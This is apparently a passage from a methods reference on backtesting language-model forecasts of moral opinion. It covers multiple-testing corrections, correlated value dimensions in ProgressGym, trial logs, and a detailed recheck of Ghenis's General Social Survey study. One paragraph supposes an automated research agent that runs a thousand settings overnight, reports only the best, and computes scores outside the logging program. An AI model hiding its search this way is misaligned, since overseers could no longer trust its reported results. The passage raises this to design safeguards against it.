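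A tester who fixes one main setting in advance needs no correction for the result at that setting. Averaging the advantage over all 28 combinations, with fixed weights, also counts as one trial, because the tester no longer picks a winner. A method that works at only one horizon will score worse on this average, but that is reasonable if nobody knew beforehand which horizon it would be.

### Why 19 dimensions are not 19 records

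Seven forecasts on each of ProgressGym's 19 value dimensions give 133 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, a method that got 80 of them right (60%) would have a p-value of about 0.01.

Qiu and colleagues obtain all 19 numbers for a century by giving one questionnaire to one language model. If the model for the 16th century was trained badly or on unusually religious texts, many dimensions will shift at once. Each question has a list of the dimensions it relates to, so one answer can count towards several. Questions about the four types of worldview ask for the model's favourite and least favourite options, so a higher score for one type tends to lower the others.

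The effect of such overlap depends on ρ, the average correlation between the method's results on different dimensions in the same century. For n dimensions, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

| Average correlation | Effective number of dimensions out of 19 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the p-value for 80 correct directions rises from 0.01 to about 0.18. Adding dimensions would barely help, because the effective number of dimensions cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 3.3 here. The correlations I have used are only examples, and a tester would have to estimate the real one from very few centuries.

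Flipping signs avoids the need for an estimate if the tester flips all 19 dimensions of a century together, but the limit of 1/128 then applies again. Even perfectly separate measurements would reflect the same Reformation and Industrial Revolution, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the real-world data consist of "only one single trajectory".

### A candid p-value

The ProgressGym paper also gives a good example of how to report a pattern noticed in the results. Its third hypothesis is based on scores rising or falling steadily with the order of extrapolation, which happened in 7 of 10 settings. Three different scores can be arranged in six ways, two of which are steady, so chance would produce a steady pattern a third of the time. The probability of steady patterns in at least 7 of 10 settings is then about 0.02, which matches the p-value of 0.01955 in the paper's footnote.

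Qiu and colleagues call this p-value "only meant as an intuition pump and not rigorous evidence" because the same data had suggested the hypothesis.

The footnote is specific enough to reveal other problems with the calculation. It treats the ten settings as independent, although they share training data and methods. The published results include all three scores for only nine settings, six of which are steady. The tenth is presumably the one in which both extrapolation methods failed to complete the task. Leaving it out raises the p-value to 0.04. The paper also draws three hypotheses from the same table of results, and multiplying 0.01955 by three gives 0.059. No correction can account for other patterns that the team would have reported if they had appeared.

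### Keeping a log of trials

Bonferroni, Holm and the deflated Sharpe ratio need the number of trials, while the reality check, sign-flipping and symmetric cross-validation need the full series of results from every trial. Bailey and colleagues argue that a backtest without the number of trials makes it impossible to assess the risk of overfitting. A useful log has one entry per run:

| Entry | Reason for recording it |
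|---|---|
| Date, code version and data release | Lets another person repeat the run |
| Cutoff, horizon, baseline, questions and coding | Identifies the setting |
| Random seed | Rerunning until a good seed turns up is also a search |
| Error at every date for the method and the baseline | Resampling and clustering need the full series |
| Crashes and unusable output | Dropping failed runs hides part of the search |
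| Person or program that started the run | Shows which search it belonged to |
| What changed as a result | Separates runs that guided development from routine checks |

People who fill in a log by hand will leave out runs, especially disappointing ones. It is better for the program that computes the scores to write the entry before it returns a result, so that nobody can see a score without leaving a record.

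Counting every setting tried matters even more when automated agents do the research. An agent told to improve the skill ratio might try a thousand combinations overnight and report one, and nobody will have looked at the other 999. They still count as trials, because the agent used their scores to choose which one to report. If all thousand were independent and useless, the best would be expected to reach about 3.3 standard errors by chance. The log has to cover every copy of the agent, including copies run in parallel or stopped early. An agent with direct access to the outcome data can compute scores without the logging program, so the data should be available only through that program.

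Other groups' runs are harder to count. *Backtesting* notes that researchers have tested at least 316 factors to explain differences in share returns, and anyone who proposes another has to allow for those tests. The organisers of ProgressGym's public leaderboard can count submissions but not the private runs behind them. Qiu and colleagues searched for training settings that would best instil historical values in their models, but did not report how many they tried. They later trained a second set of models. Although their search aimed to improve the historical record rather than any method's score, a log should still state which set of models each run used.

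When the total number of trials is unknown, a tester can report the largest number for which the result would remain significant after correction. Under Bonferroni, this is 0.05 divided by the p-value, rounded down. A p-value of 0.002 remains significant for up to 25 trials, and a result of seven correct directions out of seven for up to six. For a public dataset such as the General Social Survey, which researchers have analysed for half a century, 25 is a small number. Readers can judge whether the tester, the tester's agents and everyone else who has worked on the same data are likely to have together run no more trials than the reported number.

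## Checking a finished backtest: forecasts of American moral opinion

Someone judging a finished backtest usually has only the paper and any public data. That is enough to check much of Max Ghenis's study testing language models on the General Social Survey, because he prints many of his forecasts and NORC publishes the survey's results. Ghenis works at PolicyEngine, which builds policy simulation tools, and published the study on his personal project site. It is a working paper, so some details are probably unfinished. The PDF is dated 23 February 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared.

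### Three headline figures

Ghenis lists 17 survey questions, although he gives the total as 16. For each, he uses the share of people who gave the answer he classes as liberal, such as "not wrong at all" for same-sex relations. Other questions concern abortion, marijuana, the death penalty, government spending and trust in other people.

He gave each model the earlier shares with their years, described the question and asked for a single number. In the example he prints, he tells GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to act as a social scientist in 2021 and gives it six shares for same-sex relations, from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. Each of the six is higher than the last. The General Social Survey's raw counts, which cover 28 surveys over the same period, show a fall from 16% in 1976 to 12% in 1987.

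The study has three headline comparisons, which use different settings. The last column's baseline error is calculated from the survey's counts.

| | Introduction | Main results | Clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | GPT-4o |
| Questions | 17 | 16 | Same-sex relations |
| Cutoff | 2021 | 2010 | 2021 |
| Horizon | 3 years | 14 years | 3 years |
| Baseline | Historical average | No change | No change |
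| Model's error | 4.8 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| Baseline's error | 10.6 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| Skill ratio | 2.2 | 1.44 | 0.5 |

In his introduction, Ghenis writes that language models did 2.2 times better than time-series baselines, and names a straight line and two standard statistical methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing. He reports no forecast errors for any of the three in his results. The settings in the first column come from *Simulating Values*, a book chapter about the same research, which has the only published table that seems to produce the 2.2 figure. In that table, 2.2 is the error ratio against the historical average, which isn't one of the three baselines. Against a straight line, the ratio is 7.2/4.8 = 1.5.

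The historical average is a very weak baseline for opinions that have changed a lot. For same-sex relations, the average of the 28 surveys up to 2021 is 27%, which misses the 2024 figure by 28 points. The no-change forecast misses by about 7 points.

Neither publication gives the error of a no-change forecast for all 17 questions between 2021 and 2024. Ghenis prints the shares in both years for six of them, and the average change is 3.3 points. For GPT-4o's average error of 4.8 points to beat the no-change forecast over all 17, the other eleven must have moved by more than 5.6 points on average. Of the six, only same-sex relations moved that far. The no-change forecast may therefore have beaten GPT-4o, but the missing figures are needed to confirm this.

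### Recomputing the forecasts from 2010

The second comparison is easier to check because Ghenis prints every forecast. The table gives changes in percentage points. The no-change baseline's error equals the size of the actual change.

| Share who… | 2010 | Predicted change | Actual change | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of the ban on school prayer | 44% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Think women are suited to politics | 79% | +2 | +3 | 1 |
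| Want more spent on education | 72% | +3 | +4 | 1 |
| Favour gun permits | 74% | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Call themselves liberal | 29% | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Want more spent on the environment | 57% | +3 | +9 | 6 |
| Want more spent on health | 60% | +20 | +14 | 6 |
| Think people can be trusted | 33% | −2 | −8 | 6 |
| Think people try to be fair | 38% | +2 | +8 | 6 |
| Want marijuana legalised | 48% | +12 | +20 | 8 |
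| Accept premarital sex | 53% | +3 | +12 | 9 |
| Want government to reduce inequality | 42% | +3 | +12 | 9 |
| Want government to help the poor | 28% | +2 | +11 | 9 |
| Oppose the death penalty | 32% | −2 | +8 | 10 |
| Accept abortion for any reason | 44% | +2 | +16 | 14 |
| Want more spent on racial issues | 34% | +3 | +17 | 14 |

The errors add up to 103 points for the model and 148 for the no-change forecast, which confirms the averages of 6.4 and 9.2 and the ratio of 1.44. The model was closer on 14 of the 16 questions. Using root-mean-square error instead gives a ratio of 1.40, so the result is similar under both error measures.

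Ghenis miscounts the correct directions. He reports 15 out of 16 but marks two as wrong, on the death penalty and on the share of people who call themselves liberal. That leaves 14, or 88% instead of 94%. The "always more liberal" baseline gets 13 right, so the model beats it by one question.

On 14 of the 16 questions, the model predicted a change of only two or three points. The two exceptions, marijuana and health spending, account for 20 of the 45 points by which its total error is smaller. Without them the ratio falls to about 1.3. Raising every share by the same 8 points would have given an average error of 6.1, slightly better than the model. This shows that the model's forecasts have no clear advantage over a uniform shift, although the comparison isn't fair, because nobody in 2010 knew that 8 was a good number.

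The table omits the question on same-sex relations. The omission probably makes little difference to the average. Acceptance rose by about 12 points between 2010 and 2024, so even a forecast of 75%, which would have been 20 points too high, would leave the ratio at 1.3. But this is the question on which the other test failed, and a reader can't tell whether it was left out by accident.

The 16 questions also cover the same period of history. If we assume an average correlation of 0.3 between the model's results on different questions, the 16 questions provide about as much evidence as three independent tests.

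### Fourteen years or three

The nominal horizon of this test is the 14 years between the 2010 cutoff and the 2024 survey. The effective horizon is the part of that period after the model's training text ends. Ghenis gives September 2021 as the end of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's training text, and NORC collected the 2024 answers between April and December of that year, so the effective horizon is about three years. By September 2021, NORC had also published four surveys from after the 2010 cutoff, dated 2012 to 2018.

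A fairer no-change baseline would start from the 2018 survey, the latest available to the model. Ghenis gives the 2018 share for five of the 16 questions.

| Question | No change from 2010 | No change from 2018 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarital sex | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Spending on racial issues | 17 | 5 | 14 |
| Abortion | 16 | 10 | 14 |
| Gun permits | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Death penalty | 8 | 3 | 10 |
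| Average error | 11.4 | 4.6 | 9.8 |

The skill ratio on these five questions is 1.2 against no change from 2010 and 0.5 against no change from 2018.

The forecast for spending on racial issues is some evidence against a large look-ahead leak. The share who wanted more spending had reached 56% by 2018, yet the model predicted 37% for 2024. If it had drawn on later surveys in its training data, its forecast should have been closer. The large rises it predicted for marijuana and health spending could still come from memorized survey results, or from extending steep earlier trends. Rerunning the forecasts without the questions' names and dates would help separate the two explanations. Ghenis lists contamination as a possible problem with these results.

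### The clean test

GPT-4o's training text ends in October 2023, so it can't contain the 2024 results. Ghenis calls the 2024 test methodologically clean and reports individual forecasts for two questions. GPT-4o predicted that 69% would accept same-sex relations, but the observed share was 54.7%. It predicted that 73% would support legalising marijuana, and the observed share was 68.5%.

The no-change forecast for same-sex relations has about half the error of GPT-4o's forecast. Ghenis doesn't report the last share before 2024 for marijuana, so the same comparison can't be made from the study. NORC has also used two versions of the marijuana question in the General Social Survey since 2021, *grassv* and *grassnv*, so the baseline would depend on how the tester combined them.

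The way the tester draws a straight line determines whether it beats GPT-4o. Ghenis defines his linear baseline as a least-squares regression of the share on the year, which chooses the line with the smallest total squared error. Fitted to all 28 surveys up to 2021, it predicts 56% for same-sex relations in 2024 and misses by less than 2 points. Fitted to the six surveys in the prompt, it predicts 61%. The line through only two surveys, used earlier for cutoffs in 2021, missed by 12 or 13 points. The 28-survey forecast was partly lucky. Its line was already 9 points below the observed share in 2021, so it predicted a fall only because it fitted the recent surveys badly.

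GPT-4o's training text could also have included two warning signs, because it extended past May 2023. That month, NORC released its 2022 data, in which acceptance was 61%, and Gallup recorded the 7-point drop in moral acceptance described earlier. But the survey data in the prompt stopped at 2021. It isn't clear why the 2022 survey was left out, and including it might have lowered the forecast.

The study gives the wrong release date for the 2024 data. Ghenis writes that they came out in late 2024, but NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) describes them as just released in June 2025. The error doesn't matter for GPT-4o, but it would matter to anyone choosing a newer model whose training text ends in early 2025.

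### Did opinion really fall?

The survey changed how it interviewed people during the period of the test. For most of its history, interviewers visited people at home. In 2021 the pandemic forced NORC to use only the internet and telephone. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46% of respondents in 2022 answered online and 44% face to face. Ghenis instead describes the 2021 survey as partly in person and the later ones as mainly online. People may answer sensitive questions differently when no interviewer is present, so a shift since 2018 could partly reflect the change in interviewing method. For this reason, NORC asks users in *What's New in 2024* to take extra care with all three surveys since 2018.

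The change of mode seems unlikely to explain the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations. NORC used the same design in 2022 and 2024, and acceptance still dropped from 61% to 55%. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* also places the question among those less likely to depend on mode, but this isn't conclusive, because NORC screened 163 questions with a Bonferroni correction, which makes moderate effects easy to miss.

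Gallup's telephone polls provide an outside check. Gallup (2026) found that 62% of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in May 2026, 9 points below the 2022 peak. Each poll has a 5-point margin of error, but the readings have now been lower for four years in a row.

Other questions in the study are less secure. NORC says that answers about spending on racial issues probably depend on survey mode, and that the questions on abortion and on health spending need further investigation. It did not assess five of the 17 questions, including those on marijuana and trust. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey*, a preprint, compares 143 attitude questions from 2022 and 2024. On 70% of them, answers given face to face or by telephone were closer to the 2016–2018 level than answers given online. Some apparent changes since 2018 may therefore come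 from the online answers, although answers closer to the old level aren't necessarily more accurate.

A tester can check this directly because NORC randomly chose which households to approach in person first and which to invite online first. The General Social Survey's *modesequence* variable identifies the two groups, which had 1,511 and 1,798 respondents in 2024. A fall that appears in both groups is harder to attribute to the survey mode.

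Weights are another possible source of error. Ghenis doesn't mention using them, and most of the shares he prints for same-sex relations up to 2022 match the unweighted counts. One exception is the share for 2000, which is 29% in both the counts and his example prompt but 27% in his results. Weights have become more important since 2022, when NORC began to follow up only about a fifth of the households that ignored its online invitation.

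### Ranges adjusted on the answers

Ghenis also asked GPT-4o for ranges. Its 80% ranges contained the observed share for only 59% of the 17 questions in 2024. He then found that multiplying the width of every range by 1.21 gave the best score on those same 2024 results, and he used that factor to widen the ranges for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Because the 2024 results determined how much the ranges were widened, they can't show whether the widened ranges are reliable. *Simulating Values* calls the coverage after the adjustment proper but gives no figure. If the errors follow a normal distribution, widening ranges with 59% coverage by a factor of 1.21 raises the coverage to only about 68%. Reaching 80% would take a factor of about 1.55. A three-year test also can't show how wide a range for 2100 should be. The range for marijuana in 2050 runs from 57% to 103%, and the range for premarital sex is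 as wide in 2030 as in 2100.

Ghenis publishes these long-range forecasts so that others can score them, which few people who write about moral change do. He asks readers to treat them as registered predictions, not reliable projections. But the study and the book chapter give different forecasts for same-sex relations in 2030. The study predicts 66%, with an 80% range of 57–75%, while the chapter predicts 62%, with a range of 49–75%. If the share stays at 55%, it will fall within the chapter's range but outside the study's.

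### A checklist for any moral backtest

The quickest checks come first. The first four need little more than the paper and a calculator, and a serious failure in one of them may make the rest unnecessary.

| Check | What it finds in this study |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the model, data, cutoff, horizon and baseline behind each headline figure | The 2.2 uses the historical average, not the baselines in the introduction |
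| 2. Recompute the figures from the published forecasts | The 1.44 is correct; the count of directions should be 14, not 15 |
| 3. Compare the questions listed with the questions reported | Same-sex relations is missing from the 2010 test; the clean test gives forecasts for only two questions |
| 4. Add the simple baselines that the author left out | "Always more liberal" gets 13 of 16 directions; no change halves GPT-4o's error on same-sex relations |
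| 5. Find the latest information the method could have used | GPT-3.5's text runs to September 2021, so about three of the 14 years are unseen |
| 6. Count the separate periods | All 16 forecasts from 2010 cover the same one |
| 7. Ask for a log of trials | There is none; Ghenis names three models, three example cutoffs and four baselines, which allow 36 combinations |
| 8. Check how the survey measured the outcome | The mode changed in 2021, and Ghenis doesn't mention using weights |
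| 9. Look for anything the tester adjusted on the final period | The width of the ranges |
| 10. Check whether the author treats successes and failures alike | The fall in 2024 is a critical failure in the introduction but noise in the discussion |

Ghenis may not have run all 36 combinations in the seventh check. He mentions initial experiments with Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, but gives no results for them, so a reader can't tell how many trials came before the published ones.

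On the tenth check, either reading of the 2024 fall is defensible. Acceptance is still far above its 1990 level, and one survey can't establish a new trend. But anyone who dismisses a three-year miss as irrelevant to long-run forecasting would also have to dismiss a three-year success. Ghenis takes the stricter view in his conclusion and calls the result cautionary.

### What a plan would have changed

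Ghenis acknowledges that he didn't preregister the study, that its framing changed during the analysis, and that his choice of questions may favor the models, since answers to all the questions had shown some historical change. A preregistered plan would have named one main comparison, so that readers would not have to choose between ratios of 2.2, 1.44 and 0.5. It would also have required him to report every question against every baseline, including same-sex relations from the 2010 cutoff.

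The sample plan earlier in this reference requires a skill ratio of at least 1.1 against every baseline. GPT-4o's forecast for same-sex relations fails that standard. The 2010 test meets it against the no-change baseline, but the overall result is undecided until someone calculates the errors of the drift baseline, the damped trend and the average of similar questions. Those calculations need only survey data that NORC has already published. The data release matters here too, because Ghenis used the second release, and NORC's *Release Notes for GSS 1972-2024 Release 3* (2026) describe further changes in the third.

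His analysis of who changed their minds counts as exploratory, because he did it after seeing the fall. He describes the fall as concentrated among Republicans and young adults. Acceptance did drop most among Republicans, by 7 points, compared with 5 among Democrats and 2 among independents, which fits his suggestion of a political backlash. But the fall wasn't particular to young adults, since acceptance dropped by 10 points both among people under 30 and among those aged 45 to 64.

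No plan could have removed the 2012 to 2018 surveys from GPT-3.5's training text or turned one 14-year period into several. Ghenis proposes repeating the test with older models such as GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so the test could cover at least five years that the model had not seen. But GPT-2 is much less capable than GPT-4o, so if it failed, a tester would not know whether opinion was unpredictable or the model was too weak to predict it.
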